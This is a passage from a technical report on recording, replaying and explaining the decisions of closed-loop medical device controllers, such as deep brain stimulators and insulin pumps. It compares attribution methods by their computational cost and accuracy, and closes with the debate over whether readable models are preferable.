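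The recorder should copy $x_t$ at the last moment before the model reads it, after all filtering, averaging and scaling. If it records only the raw signal, the analyst has to repeat the preprocessing exactly, which is hard even with good documentation. *Analysis-rcs-data* (Sellers, Gilron and colleagues, 2021) describes software for the Summit RC+S, an implanted brain stimulator that Medtronic built for research. The software uses the implant's raw recordings to recompute the band power that the implant calculated. To do this, it has to convert millivolts back into the implant's internal units, reproduce the shape of the implant's analysis window, and account for the implant using 250 samples when the setting says 256. In one patient's recording, the recomputed values differed from the implant's own by 1.78%, with a root mean square error of about 4% of the range. That is accurate enough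 for choosing a threshold, which is the software's purpose, but not for replaying decisions near that threshold.

Internal state matters most in recurrent networks, which carry numbers from each cycle to the next, but simpler controllers have it too. In the fast mode of the approved Parkinson's stimulator, the state includes how long the signal has been above the threshold. A replay that starts halfway through the required time without that value will raise the current too late. The recorder needs to save the full state only occasionally, because the analyst can run the model forward from a saved state. In a model that adapts in use, the changing weights are also part of the state.

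A hash of the compiled file identifies the model more reliably than a version number, which isn't precise enough because two builds with the same weights can round differently. The hash is a short number calculated from the file, and it almost certainly changes if any bit of the file does. The manufacturer also has to keep the file itself and the libraries it ran with.

The settings include every limit and threshold that a clinician can adjust, and anything the patient can switch on or off. In their viewpoint, Schopp and colleagues want the system to log each change a patient makes to the sensors. They also want software to automatically exclude and log inaccurate measurements, such as those from a failing sensor. For replay, the recorder should keep and flag those measurements, because if the device acted on one, the faulty reading explains what it did.

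Few controllers use random numbers, but some networks do, for example to estimate their own uncertainty. An analyst can reproduce those numbers from the seed, the number from which a program generates its random sequence, only if they also know how many numbers the device had already drawn. The record of each cycle needs a cycle number that never restarts, the time the reading arrived and the time the output left. Without these, an analyst cannot tell a late cycle from a missing one.

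The record must contain both the network's raw output and the action the system took. Suppose the network's output is 3.4 milliamperes, the clinician has set a limit of 3.0, and the current can rise only gradually, so the patient gets 2.1. An attribution for the 3.4 output may describe the network correctly, but it doesn't explain why the patient got 2.1.

### How much storage it takes

Suppose a future stimulator samples four channels 250 times a second, at 2 bytes a sample, and runs its network five times a second on eight 4-byte features. The raw signal takes 2 kB a second, or about 173 MB a day. The features take 160 bytes a second, or about 14 MB a day. Recording the cycle count, the two times, the raw output, the delivered current and a number that identifies the settings takes six more 4-byte numbers per cycle, or about 10 MB a day.

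| Record | Size per day | What an analyst can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | 173 MB | Whether a feature reflected brain activity or an artefact, and how other settings would have processed the signal | What the network computed, unless the analyst can repeat the preprocessing exactly |
| Eight features, with state, model and settings | 14 MB and up | How much each feature contributed to the output | Whether the features reflected brain activity |
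| Output, action and times | 10 MB | When the treatment changed, and whether a safety limit altered it | Which inputs led to the change |
| Hourly event counts | Under 1 kB | How often the device acted | Anything about a single decision |

The internal state can take more storage than the features. If the network carries 64 numbers of 4 bytes each, saving them every cycle takes about 111 MB a day, but saving them once a minute takes less than 0.4 MB. The analyst can then reach any decision by running the model forward at most 300 cycles from a saved state, which takes seconds. An insulin pump needs little storage because, with a five-minute cycle, it makes only 288 decisions a day. At a generous 1 kB each, they fill about 105 MB in a year.

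A sensible compromise for the stimulator is to record the features and outputs all the time and the raw signal only around events of interest. An early specification sheet for the Summit RC+S from the NIH BRAIN Initiative, a US research programme, describes a loop recorder for this purpose. The recorder keeps overwriting a buffer with the latest signal. When a timer, the detector or the patient triggers it, it saves several minutes of signal from before the event as well as what follows.

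### How recording disturbs the device

The probe effect is a change in a system's behaviour or timing caused by observing it. According to *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018), observing a system with hardware inherently avoids this effect, while observing it with software usually causes at least a little of it.

A recorder adds instructions to every cycle. Its writes also compete with the model for memory and can push the model's weights out of the processor's fast cache, slowing the model's next run even after the recorder has finished. Permanent storage can cause much longer delays. Flash memory must erase a whole block before it can rewrite any of it, and a controller that waits for the erase may miss its deadline once in thousands of cycles, which a short test would probably not reveal. The compiler can also affect timing. *Towards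 Solving the Challenge of Minimal Overhead Monitoring* (2023) cites work by Horky and colleagues on Java programs, in which a probe's presence and the optimisations it may prompt both affected running time.

Published overhead figures for embedded systems are scarce, and the most useful ones are for a task other than recording decisions. *Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software* (2026) measures the overhead of finding out which parts of a program have run. The test program was SQLite, a database, running on a Cortex-A53, a common embedded processor. Ordinary instrumentation, which keeps its counters on the processor under test, increased execution time by 147% and code size by 62.5%. Sending the program's path out through the chip's trace hardware and counting elsewhere reduced those increases to 15.6% and 1.3%. The remaining slowdown arose because the compiler had to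 skip some optimisations that would have made the path impossible to follow.

A decision recorder should add much less overhead than either, since the one for the stimulator above writes only 56 bytes every 200 milliseconds, apart from the occasional saved state. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that hardware tracing has no overhead. It can also use battery power. *Towards Solving the Challenge of Minimal Overhead Monitoring* also cites Bara and colleagues, who found this for monitoring hardware in a processor core.

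*From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (2025) reports that hardware tracing gives precise timestamps with negligible disturbance, but requires special equipment and often misses the higher layers of software. A more basic problem is that most neural networks take the same path through the program whatever the input. A tester can therefore use an instruction trace to see exactly when each cycle began and ended, but not why the output rose, unless the hardware also exports the data. Testers also cannot connect a trace cable to an implant in a patient's chest. Trace ports are therefore mainly useful in the laboratory, for checking how much a software recorder disturbs the timing.

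The software recorder can be simple. It reserves a fixed block of memory when the device starts and uses it as a ring buffer, in which the newest entry replaces the oldest. It writes the same number of bytes every cycle so that its running time varies as little as possible. A separate, lower-priority task copies the buffer to storage or to the radio when the controller is idle. If that task falls behind, the device loses part of the record and counts the lost entries, but does not delay the treatment.

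For a device still in development, the best protection is to leave the recorder on permanently, including during the clinical trial. The trial then validates the device with the recorder's effect on timing included, and removing the recorder later would require testing. This doesn't help with a device already in use, because adding a recorder to it is a software change that has to pass the same tests as adding an explainer.

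### What two brain implants record and lose

The Summit RC+S can send out most of the data needed for replay. Sellers and colleagues list the raw signal, up to eight band powers, the patient's movement, the settings, and the state of the detector and the stimulation. Replay is easier because the controller is simple. Each of its two detectors combines up to four band powers in a linear formula and compares the result with thresholds.

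*Long-term wireless streaming of neural recordings for circuit discovery and adaptive stimulation* (Gilron, Little and colleagues, 2021) describes how the data leave the body. The implant sends them by short-range radio to a relay that the patient carries. The relay passes them by Bluetooth to a tablet up to 12 metres away, which encrypts them and uploads them to the university's cloud storage. Five patients streamed more than 2,600 hours of data. The team recorded about four-fifths of those hours before turning on the stimulation, so those hours contain no treatment decisions to explain.

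The implant doesn't check whether its packets arrive, and 1% to 5% of them were lost even when the patient was in range. A packet covers about 50 milliseconds, so a loss rate of 1% means a missing packet every five seconds on average. Each data stream has its own packets, so the raw signal may be missing at one moment and the band power at another. The two clocks make it harder to align the data. One counts whole seconds, the other counts tenths of a millisecond but restarts every 6.5 seconds, and Sellers and colleagues found that they drift apart by several seconds over a ten-hour recording.

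*PELP* (Dastin-van Rijn, Provenza and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to measure the gaps in a recording. The stimulation pulses appear in the recording at a fixed rhythm, so the timing of the pulses after a gap shows how many samples are missing. The method does not recover the lost values. It needs constant stimulation, and the published version does not work for closed-loop stimulation, the case where there are decisions to explain.

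Streaming also drains the battery. In the epilepsy study *Modulating limbic circuits in temporal lobe epilepsy*, which used the same implant, patients who streamed continuously during stimulation had to recharge every day. At 30% battery, the software stopped streaming so that treatment could continue for about three more weeks. That is the right priority, but it can leave those weeks of treatment without a streamed record.

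A future device could avoid most of these losses. According to the specification sheet, the radio link can carry more than 100 kilobits a second, and the 56-byte record needs only about 2.2. The implant could therefore keep each record in memory and resend it until the tablet confirms its arrival. Sellers and colleagues recommend that manufacturers check that data has been received, use a single clock, and explicitly mark where packets are missing.

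The NeuroPace RNS, an approved responsive neurostimulator for epilepsy, stores its recordings internally and runs out of space. Sisterson, Wozny and colleagues (2020), in *A Rational Approach to Understanding and Evaluating Responsive Neurostimulation*, examined the logs of twelve patients. The implant had room for about four recordings of 90 seconds each, and new recordings overwrote old ones. Four such recordings take up only about 450 kB in the format given in *Expert-Level Intracranial Electroencephalogram Ictal Pattern Detection by a Deep Learning Neural Network*, which has four channels, 250 samples a second and 10 bits a sample. The patients averaged 39.5 events an hour, and the recordings that reached the manufacturer's database covered a mean of 3.0% of events and a median of 0.6%.

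The RNS also lists the time and a short summary of each event. The list holds about 700 events, and once it is full, the device adds no more until the next download. At the average rate, the list fills in less than 18 hours, but the median time between downloads was 24 hours. On average, the lists were 72.9% complete.

The surviving recordings are also a biased sample. Over 90% of them come from long episodes of abnormal activity or preset times of day, according to *Non-linear Embedding Methods for Identifying Similar Brain Activity*. When Sisterson and colleagues judged the detector by the stored recordings alone, its specificity, the share of non-seizure activity it classified correctly, was 93.2%. When they weighted the recordings by the implant's fuller daily counts, it was 84.6%. An analyst who replays only stored events risks the same bias and will rarely see the moments when the device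 should have acted but didn't. Saving some cycles at random would help with both problems.

The RNS recordings also go flat during stimulation because the implant briefly blanks its amplifiers, as *Reconstructing signal during brain stimulation with Stim-BERT* explains. If the detector reads the same amplifiers, this doesn't affect replay, since the detector received the same flat signal. But the recordings don't show what the brain was doing during stimulation.

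### When replay fails

Before running an explainer, the analyst should compare the replayed raw outputs with the recorded ones, cycle by cycle. The pattern of any mismatch can help identify its cause. Tiny differences from the first cycle onward suggest that the copy runs on different hardware or libraries. A mismatch that begins right after a gap in the data suggests dropped packets, and in a recurrent network it can persist long after the data resume. If the outputs match until a certain date and differ from then on, someone has probably updated the model without logging it.

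Comparing only the actions would miss many failures. If the limit is 3.0 milliamperes, a device whose network computed 3.4 and a copy that computes 5.1 both produce an action of 3.0. The explainer would then describe a calculation that the device never made.

The manufacturer can avoid rounding differences by running the replay on a spare unit of the same device. If the model uses only integers, the manufacturer can instead use other hardware that it has shown to give identical outputs. It has to keep the spare units and every released model for as long as patients carry the implant, which for the Summit RC+S is nine years. Lost inputs can't be recovered, but the analyst can resume the replay from the next saved state. If the device saves its state every minute, a short gap affects the replay of at most about a minute of decisions.

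An approximate replay still has some value. If its outputs are within 1% of the recorded ones and the decision was far from a threshold, an attribution computed on the replay probably describes the device well. Near a threshold, the replay may produce the opposite decision, in which case the analyst would be explaining a decision the device did not make.

### The cost of a late explanation

A replayed explanation comes too late for anyone to stop the action it explains, but this hardly matters for much clinical work. In the study by Sisterson and colleagues, the team reviewed each patient's data about once a month and reprogrammed the implant 3.7 times a year on average, so an explanation that took a week would still have been in time. Limits and alarms have to protect the patient within a single cycle of a stimulator, because nobody has time to read an explanation.

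The delay does matter when a treatment acts slowly enough for someone to counteract it. Insulin keeps lowering glucose for hours after a dose. A patient who learned within minutes that the pump had responded to a falsely high sensor reading could suspend the pump and eat something, but the same explanation a week later would come too late to help. Delay also lets a repeated error continue. The patients in *Expert-Level Intracranial Electroencephalogram Ictal Pattern Detection by a Deep Learning Neural Network* downloaded their RNS recordings to a home computer every day, but the computer sent them to the manufacturer's database only once a week. At the average rate that Sisterson's team measured, an implant registers about 6,600 events in a week. If it mistakes an electrical artefact for a seizure, it can repeat the error all week before a clinician who relies on the database has any recordings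 to replay.

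## Choosing an explainer that uses the model's own arithmetic

Once an analyst can reproduce a decision exactly, the next step is to choose an explainer. The explainers that need the least computation reuse numbers the model already computes. For a linear detector, they are exact and add almost no computation. Explaining a neural network's decision takes extra calculations, which the version in the device often cannot perform.

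### Linear detectors

A linear detector multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the products and compares the total, called the score, with a threshold. Let $x_i$ be an input, $w_i$ its weight and $\bar{x}_i$ its baseline, a reference value such as the patient's average while calm. The score is then

$$s(x) = s(\bar{x}) + \sum_i w_i (x_i - \bar{x}_i),$$

and each term in the sum is the contribution of one input.

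Suppose a stimulator has three inputs, measured in standard deviations from the calm average, and switches on when the score is above zero. (The numbers are invented.)

| Input | Weight | Deviation from baseline | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta power | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Theta power | 0.5 | -1.0 | -0.5 |
| Gamma power | -0.8 | 0.5 | -0.4 |

The contributions add up to 1.5. Adding this to a calm reading's score of -1.0 gives 0.5, so the device stimulates. Beta power is responsible, because the score would be -1.9 without its contribution.

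The explanation is exact because the contributions are the terms of the detector's own sum. Computing them takes three multiplications, a negligible load even for an implant. Shapley values, which average an input's marginal contribution over all the orders in which inputs could be added, equal these contributions, because beta power raises the score by 2.4 no matter which inputs were added before it. A counterfactual takes one division. The device would have stayed off if beta power had been about 0.42 standard deviations lower, which is the score's 0.5 margin over the threshold divided by beta power's weight of 1.2.

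The contributions depend on the baseline. Suppose the clinic had taken its baseline while the patient was off medication, when beta power was one standard deviation higher. Beta's contribution would fall to 1.2 and the baseline score would rise to 0.2. The total would still be 0.5, but the baseline alone would be enough to trigger stimulation. Both explanations are correct, but each is incomplete unless its baseline is stated. High beta power explains why the device stimulates now but not in the calm state. The device would also stimulate in the unmedicated state, so there is no difference between that decision and the current one for beta power to explain.

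A clinician can also misread a weight as a fact about the brain. Suppose beta power reflects both the patient's tremor and some electrical interference, while gamma power reflects only the interference. The best detector subtracts gamma from beta to cancel the interference, so gamma gets a negative weight even though it has nothing to do with tremor. The -0.4 in the table would then only correct for the interference, and it would be wrong to conclude from it that gamma activity protects against tremor.

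### The detector in the Summit RC+S

The Summit RC+S, Medtronic's research implant, works this way. In *Practical Closed-Loop Strategies for Deep Brain Stimulation*, Prosky, Cagle and colleagues (2021) describe programming it and its predecessor, the Activa PC+S, for six patients with chronic pain, and identify the detector in both devices as linear discriminant analysis (LDA). Sellers and colleagues and *Sleep-Aware Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Control* also report LDA in the RC+S, and *Responsive deep brain stimulation for the treatment of Tourette syndrome* reports it in the PC+S. Zhu, Shin and Shoaran (2021), in *Closed-Loop Neural Prostheses with On-Chip Intelligence*, call Medtronic's detectors linear classifiers, a broader term that includes LDA.

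LDA uses recordings from two known states, such as high and low pain, to choose the weights so that the weighted sum best separates the two states. The implant only has to compute that sum, so the sum's terms would explain the score equally well if the weights came from another linear method.

The implant can subtract a mean from each input and divide by a standard deviation before applying the weights. Prosky and colleagues report that these settings often stay at their defaults of 0 and 1. With those defaults, each term in the implant's score measures an input against zero power, which is not a useful reference for a living brain. An analyst should subtract a meaningful baseline from each input afterwards, which changes the contributions but not the score.

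The terms explain the score, but the current also depends on timing rules. The score has to stay above the threshold for a set time before the current starts to ramp, as in the fast mode of the approved stimulator. Prosky and colleagues add that the device can ignore the score for a fixed time after each change, because switching the stimulation creates artefacts in the signal. In their example, a feature lasts one second but the ramp takes two, so the current makes only half the intended change. A full explanation of a change in current therefore includes the terms of every score that counted towards it and the rules that delayed or limited it.

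An input's contribution to a detector's score can have the opposite sign from its effect on the treatment. In *Sleep-Aware Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Control*, Parkinson's patients had two detectors running in each half of the brain, one for motor signs and one for sleep. The motor detector tracked a gamma signal that the researchers associate with involuntary movements, a side effect of too much treatment. In the paper's example, the current on the right side was 2.6 milliamperes when gamma was high and 3.2 when it was low, so an input that raised the detector's score lowered the current. An explanation has to identify which detector acted and how its states affect the treatment.

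Other studies with the same implant used detectors that need even less explanation. In *Adaptive deep brain stimulation timed to gait phase improves walking*, the detector used one frequency band and one threshold to time stimulation to the patient's steps, so the whole score comes from a single input.

### Decision trees and exact Shapley values

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its inputs and returns the answer stored at the end of the path it follows. That path is an exact explanation of the answer. For example, if a tree triggers stimulation because beta power was above 1.4 and the wrist was still, its whole calculation consists of those two comparisons.

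Implant designers like trees because comparisons need much less circuitry than multiplications. Zhu and colleagues designed a seizure detector with eight trees, each one to four comparisons deep, whose outputs add up to a score. It fits in 0.4 kB of memory and used 2.8 microwatts in simulation. An analyst can list the eight paths, but they are harder to understand than one, particularly when the same input appears in several trees and raises the score in some and lowers it in others.

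To save power, each tree in this design computes only one feature per time window and then moves down one level. A four-question path therefore uses features from four successive windows. Shallow trees finish sooner, and the score uses a deep tree's previous output until that tree finishes again. An explainer that treated all the features as coming from the same window would describe a calculation the chip never performed. To make an accurate explanation possible, the recorder has to save which window each tree took each feature from.

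Shapley values can condense all the paths into one number per input. For a set $M$ of inputs, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|M|-|S|-1)!}{|M|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr],$$

where $f(S)$ is the model's average output when only the inputs in $S$ have their actual values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

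Suppose a decision tree outputs 1, which turns the stimulator on, if beta power is high and the wrist is still, and outputs 0 otherwise. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, the average output is 0.25. Learning that beta is high raises the expected output to 0.5, and then learning that the wrist is still raises it to 1. Beta contributes 0.25 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, which averages to 0.375. The wrist contributes the same amount, and the two contributions plus the starting 0.25 add up to 1. These values are correct, but a reader who sees 0.375 beside each input cannot tell that either condition alone would have left the stimulator off. For a single small tree, the path through the tree is a better explanation because it shows that both conditions were required.

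The computation needed to get Shapley values directly from the formula grows quickly, because every extra input doubles the number of sets; twenty inputs have 1,048,576. Trees allow a shortcut because a tree's output depends only on the inputs along its paths. The standard algorithm, TreeSHAP, takes time proportional to $T L D^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of endpoints in a tree and $D$ the greatest depth. For eight trees with four levels and sixteen endpoints each, this is $8 \times 16 \times 4^2 = 2{,}048$ units of work. Running the trees takes at most 32 comparisons. The explanation therefore takes dozens of times as much computation as the decision, but that is still trivial for a laptop and perhaps tolerable in a wearable device.

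Trees of depth one don't need even this shortcut. Zhu and colleagues describe another group's seizure-detection chip that uses 1,024 of them. Each tree uses one input, so the score is a sum of functions of single inputs. An input's exact Shapley value is the total output of its trees minus the average of that total. This makes the detector as easy to explain as a linear one, although its response to each input need not be a straight line.

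"Exact" here means only that the algorithm calculates contributions by its own definition, without sampling. To fill in unknown inputs, some programs take values from a set of reference readings, while others use the proportions of training examples that took each branch. The two methods can give different contributions for the same decision when inputs rise and fall together, as neighbouring frequency bands often do. The method used should therefore be recorded next to the baseline.

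*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), a study about finding malicious circuits hidden in chips, describes a faster method for trees. It increases each of five inputs by 0.01, runs the model again and divides the change in output by 0.01. This took 0.16 milliseconds per explanation, against 1.10 for SHAP. But a tree's output changes only when an input crosses one of its thresholds. Most increases of 0.01 cross none, so the method gives zero even for an input that decided the outcome. If the increase does cross a threshold and the output jumps by 0.3, the result is 30. For a device built on trees, the sevenfold speedup isn't worth these distortions, since the exact calculation is already fast enough.

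### Neural networks, counted in passes

Many research devices use models that have no such readable terms. Schopp and colleagues reviewed 161 neurotechnology studies, some of which used several algorithms. Convolutional neural networks appeared in 52 studies and recurrent ones in 22, compared with 34 for tree-based models and 30 for LDA.

Most explainers for such networks rely on the gradient, which measures how much the output would change for a tiny change in each input. Computing it takes a forward pass, in which the network runs from input to output, and a backward pass, which works back through the layers using the chain rule. One backward pass gives the gradient for all inputs. It takes roughly as long as a forward pass, or somewhat longer, and the computer must keep the forward pass's intermediate results in memory until the backward pass is done.

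**Gradient times input** multiplies each input by its gradient:

$$G_i = x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear detector with a baseline of zero, this gives the terms of the sum. For a neural network, it can fail badly when the output levels off, which engineers call saturation. For example, a network with one input might have an output that rises with beta power until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. At a beta power of 2, the gradient is zero, so beta gets no credit even though the output depends only on beta. This is a serious weakness for a stimulator, because the device acts when its inputs are extreme, which is when the output is most likely to have levelled off.

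**Integrated gradients** avoids the problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero over the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives beta the full contribution of 1. With the exact integral, the contributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. A program approximates the integral using $k$ points along the path, and if the sum is too far from this difference, it needs more points.

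Each point on the path requires a forward and a backward pass. *XAI-on-RAN* suggests saving time by reusing the original forward pass and running only the backward passes. This doesn't work if the network is nonlinear anywhere along the path, because the gradient at each point depends on the intermediate results at that point. Its other suggestion, computing the points in parallel on a GPU, works but uses more memory.

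**Layer-wise relevance propagation** starts with the output and distributes it backward, layer by layer. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and connects to neuron $j$ in the next layer with weight $w_{ij}$, it receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j,$$

so each neuron passes its relevance down in proportion to what it received. If a neuron with a relevance of 0.8 got 3 from one input and 1 from another, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. The cost is one forward pass and one modified backward pass. When the denominator is close to zero, the shares become enormous, so programs usually add a small constant to it. Without that constant, in a network that has no bias terms and whose neurons simply block negative sums, the rule gives the same result as gradient times input. It therefore inherits the saturation problem unless the developer picks a different rule for some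 of the layers, and nothing in the network determines which rule is right.

**Class activation maps** need no backward pass. They suit networks that end by averaging a set of feature maps $A_k$ over all positions and combining the averages with weights $w_k$. The map at position $u$ is

$$M(u) = \sum_k w_k A_k(u),$$

and its average over all positions is the network's score, apart from a constant. This is the linear detector again, with the positions in the last layer as its inputs, and it is exact in the same sense. But those positions are coarse. A network that reduces one second of brain signal to eight positions can attribute the score only to eighths of a second, and each position also reflects some of the signal around it. If the network's first layer mixes the electrodes, the map cannot show which electrode mattered. Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks with other endings by taking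 the weights from gradients, which requires part of a backward pass.

The following counts are for one explanation on a copy of the model, including the forward pass that reproduces the decision. The last row is for the method that changes one input at a time, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Needs access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear terms, tree paths | 1 | 0 | Weights or thresholds |
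| Class activation map | 1 | 0 | Last feature maps |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | Part of 1 | Last feature maps and gradients |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | Gradients |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1 | 1, modified | All activations and weights |
| Integrated gradients, $k$ points | $k$ | $k$ | Gradients |
| Changing one input at a time | $d + 1$ | 0 | Output only |

*Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models* (2024) reports times for several of these methods on ResNet50, a large image classifier. Dividing each batch's time by its number of images gives 0.5 milliseconds per image for the plain gradient, 0.7 for Grad-CAM, 67 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, and 89 for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients also used 73 GB of memory for a batch of 16 images, while the plain gradient used 12 GB for 128.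 A stimulator's network would be thousands of times smaller, so only the ratios between methods carry over, and only approximately, because the computer spread its fixed overhead over whole batches, while a device receives one reading at a time.

Recurrent networks require extra computation that these counts leave out. An explainer can treat the state left by earlier cycles as one more input, but "the state contributed 0.7" isn't useful to a clinician. Tracing that contribution back to earlier readings requires running forward and then backward through every cycle involved. For one minute at five cycles a second, that means 300 passes in each direction for a single gradient, and fifty times as many for integrated gradients with fifty points. This is feasible in replay but far too slow to run within a control cycle.

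### The low-precision copy

A more basic problem with gradient methods is that the deployed model often has no usable gradient. Developers train networks with 32-bit numbers and usually convert them to 8-bit integers for a small chip, rounding every weight and intermediate result to one of 256 levels. Rounding makes the output change in steps, so a tiny change in the input usually has no effect, and the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The software that runs networks on small chips also usually has no code for backward passes, and it overwrites intermediate results to save memory.

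The usual workaround is to explain the original 32-bit network, which can give different answers from the deployed integer model. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra converted their image classifiers to integers, up to 8% of the predicted classes changed. For those images, an explainer run on the original network would explain an answer that the device did not give.

The analyst can find these cases by comparing the copy's output with the recorded one, then discard them or mark them as unexplained. But they will cluster near thresholds, where people most want an explanation. Even when the outputs match, the explanation can be wrong. If two inputs are both 1, the formulas $2x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$ both give 2, although the first doesn't use $x_2$. A converted network is much closer to its original than these two formulas are to each other, so the explanations will usually be similar, but a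 developer still has to measure how similar.

A better copy rounds at every point in its forward pass where the device does, so its outputs can match the device's exactly. In the backward pass, it ignores the individual steps that rounding creates and uses their overall slope. The gradient is then partly a convention, but it is computed with the device's weights and for the device's output. Tools for training low-precision networks already work this way, so many developers could make this copy with little extra work. They should check it against the device bit for bit, because the tools do not always round exactly as the chip does.

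Some methods avoid the gradient and can run on the deployed model. Class activation maps need only the last feature maps, but exposing these as an extra output requires a new build that must pass the non-interference tests. Changing one input at a time needs only the model's existing output. Each change has to be larger than a rounding step, or the output will stay the same, as it did with trees. For a controller with eight band powers, this method takes nine runs, fewer than integrated gradients, and doesn't require a copy of the model at a different precision. On raw signals with hundreds of samples, it takes hundreds of runs, and changing a single sample produces a signal that no electrode would record.

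### Special hardware and small chips

If an explanation method is too slow, a developer can look for faster hardware. *ApproXAI* (Siddique, Khalil and Hoque, 2025) uses deliberately inexact multipliers to try to cut the energy use of three explanation methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. It reports that this nearly halved power consumption in tests on three image and malware classifiers.

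Inexact multipliers did not make the explanations faster. On VGG16, an image network, integrated gradients took 4.77 seconds for ten inputs with inexact multipliers and 4.7 with exact ones, while Shapley values took 19.5 and 19.2 seconds. Those times were measured on a TPU, Google's chip for neural networks. The same integrated gradients took 457 seconds on an ordinary processor. The fastest result, for ResNet50, was about a tenth of a second per input, which is the full cycle of a device running at 10 Hz.

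Siddique and colleagues target small devices but ran the timing tests on Google's cloud service, using a TPU v2, a Tesla T4 GPU and an Intel Xeon. They calculated the TPU's power use by simulating a circuit design, and estimated the GPU's from the multiplier's. We can therefore learn little from the results about battery-powered devices, except that inexact multipliers could save energy there too.

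The quality of the explanations is also in doubt. For its sample images, the paper reports correlations between -0.005 and 0.025, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. It calls the 0.025 good, although that result comes from the highest setting, where the multiplier is as accurate as an ordinary 32-bit one. A comparison with the exact explanation should give a correlation close to 1 at that setting. Either the paper compared against something else or the measure doesn't work, so the correlations can't show that the approximation is harmless. A malware example is more reassuring, because the approximation kept the three most important of five time steps in the same order, although it reduced the largest weight from 0.78 to 0.65.

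Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a developer can rewire after manufacture, are another option. According to Siddique and colleagues, Bhat and colleagues built a complete gradient-based explainer for small devices on an FPGA in 2022. This could help in a medical device because the explainer gets its own circuits and doesn't compete with the controller for a processor. Siddique and colleagues object that every application needs its own circuit design. That would matter less to a manufacturer that sells one model in thousands of devices than to a researcher who tries a new model every week.

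*Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) raises a stronger objection, that the methods on the FPGA suffer from saturation. It keeps integrated gradients but spaces the points unevenly along the path. If the output changes only in a short stretch, most evenly spaced points fall where it doesn't change, so a few well-placed points can work as well. The paper also notes that two other improvements to the path give better image maps but need more steps. For a device, reducing the number of passes in this way looks more promising than reducing the resources each pass uses, because it needs no special chip.

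The methods that need the least computation might fit on a microcontroller, the kind of small chip found in wearable devices. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues, 2026) compares 67 versions of such methods, nearly all variants of class activation maps, on a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. All of them share the network's one forward pass. For a batch of 16 images, that pass and the basic map together took 43 to 45 milliseconds. Simplifying the map afterwards, for instance by keeping only its strongest tenth, added at most 0.2 milliseconds in the examples reported.

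Dehghani and colleagues state that none of these timings comes from a microcontroller. Their memory figures are assumptions based on a generic Cortex-M7 chip with 512 kB of working memory. They set aside 328 kB for the model and the system, which leaves 184 kB for an explainer. In their catalogue of methods, they list Grad-CAM as suitable only for a larger computer. The network classified 67% of the test images correctly, about as many as it would have by always naming the most common lesion in the collection. The study is useful evidence that an activation map adds little computing time once the forward pass is done, but a developer would still have to time it on the real chip with the controller running.

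### Whether to use a readable controller instead

Much of this effort would be unnecessary if the controller were readable. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to it and could replace it. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in places, and the user can't tell where. She also argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate. Simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the inputs are already meaningful quantities. Many different models usually fit the same data almost equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is readable.

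The point about wrong explanations applies most directly to surrogate models, which are separate from the network and have their own errors. Integrated gradients on an exact copy makes no errors about what it measures, but eight contributions cannot fully describe a network with thousands of weights, and readers may read too much into them. The point about accuracy applies well to brain stimulators because their inputs are typically band powers, which neurologists already understand. It applies less well if a network learns its own features from the raw signal.

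Zhu and colleagues also argue for interpretable models, on engineering grounds. They propose decision trees for closed-loop stimulation because it is safety-critical, which favours an interpretable decision process. Interpretable models also tend to use less power. The two neural-network chips whose power use they list consumed 249 microwatts and 77 milliwatts, while their own eight trees consumed 2.8 microwatts in simulation. The three systems performed different tasks (migraine, emotion and seizure detection), so the gap is only a rough indication.

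The usual reply to Rudin is that complex models sometimes perform better, and that a patient may care more about having fewer seizures than about how easily an engineer can read the detector. Some evidence that complexity helps comes from relatively simple models. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of 12 Parkinson's patients in which boosted trees with five features detected 89.2% of tremor episodes, on average half a second before they began. They describe this as significantly better than the usual threshold on beta power. The trial that compared predictive control with PID in insulin delivery also favored the more complex method. Banning anything more complicated than a threshold would leave some patients with worse symptoms.

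But boosted trees and predictive control are far more readable than a neural network, so these results don't show that anyone needs a black box. Showing that would require testing both kinds of model on the same patients. The closest comparison in the review by Zhu and colleagues involves seizure detectors tested on public scalp recordings from a children's hospital in Boston. One detector used a non-linear support vector machine, which scores a reading by its similarity to stored examples and has no simple terms to print. It detected 95.1% of seizures. A pair of linear support vector machines, trained separately to catch seizures and to avoid false alarms, detected 95.7%. Both designs gave 0.27 false alarms an hour. An earlier design with a single linear detector detected only 82.7% of seizures.

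This supports Rudin, since two readable detectors matched an unreadable one. But different teams built the chips using different features, and the number of patients was 23 in one case and 24 in the other. Zhu and colleagues warn that such differences make comparisons difficult even within one collection.

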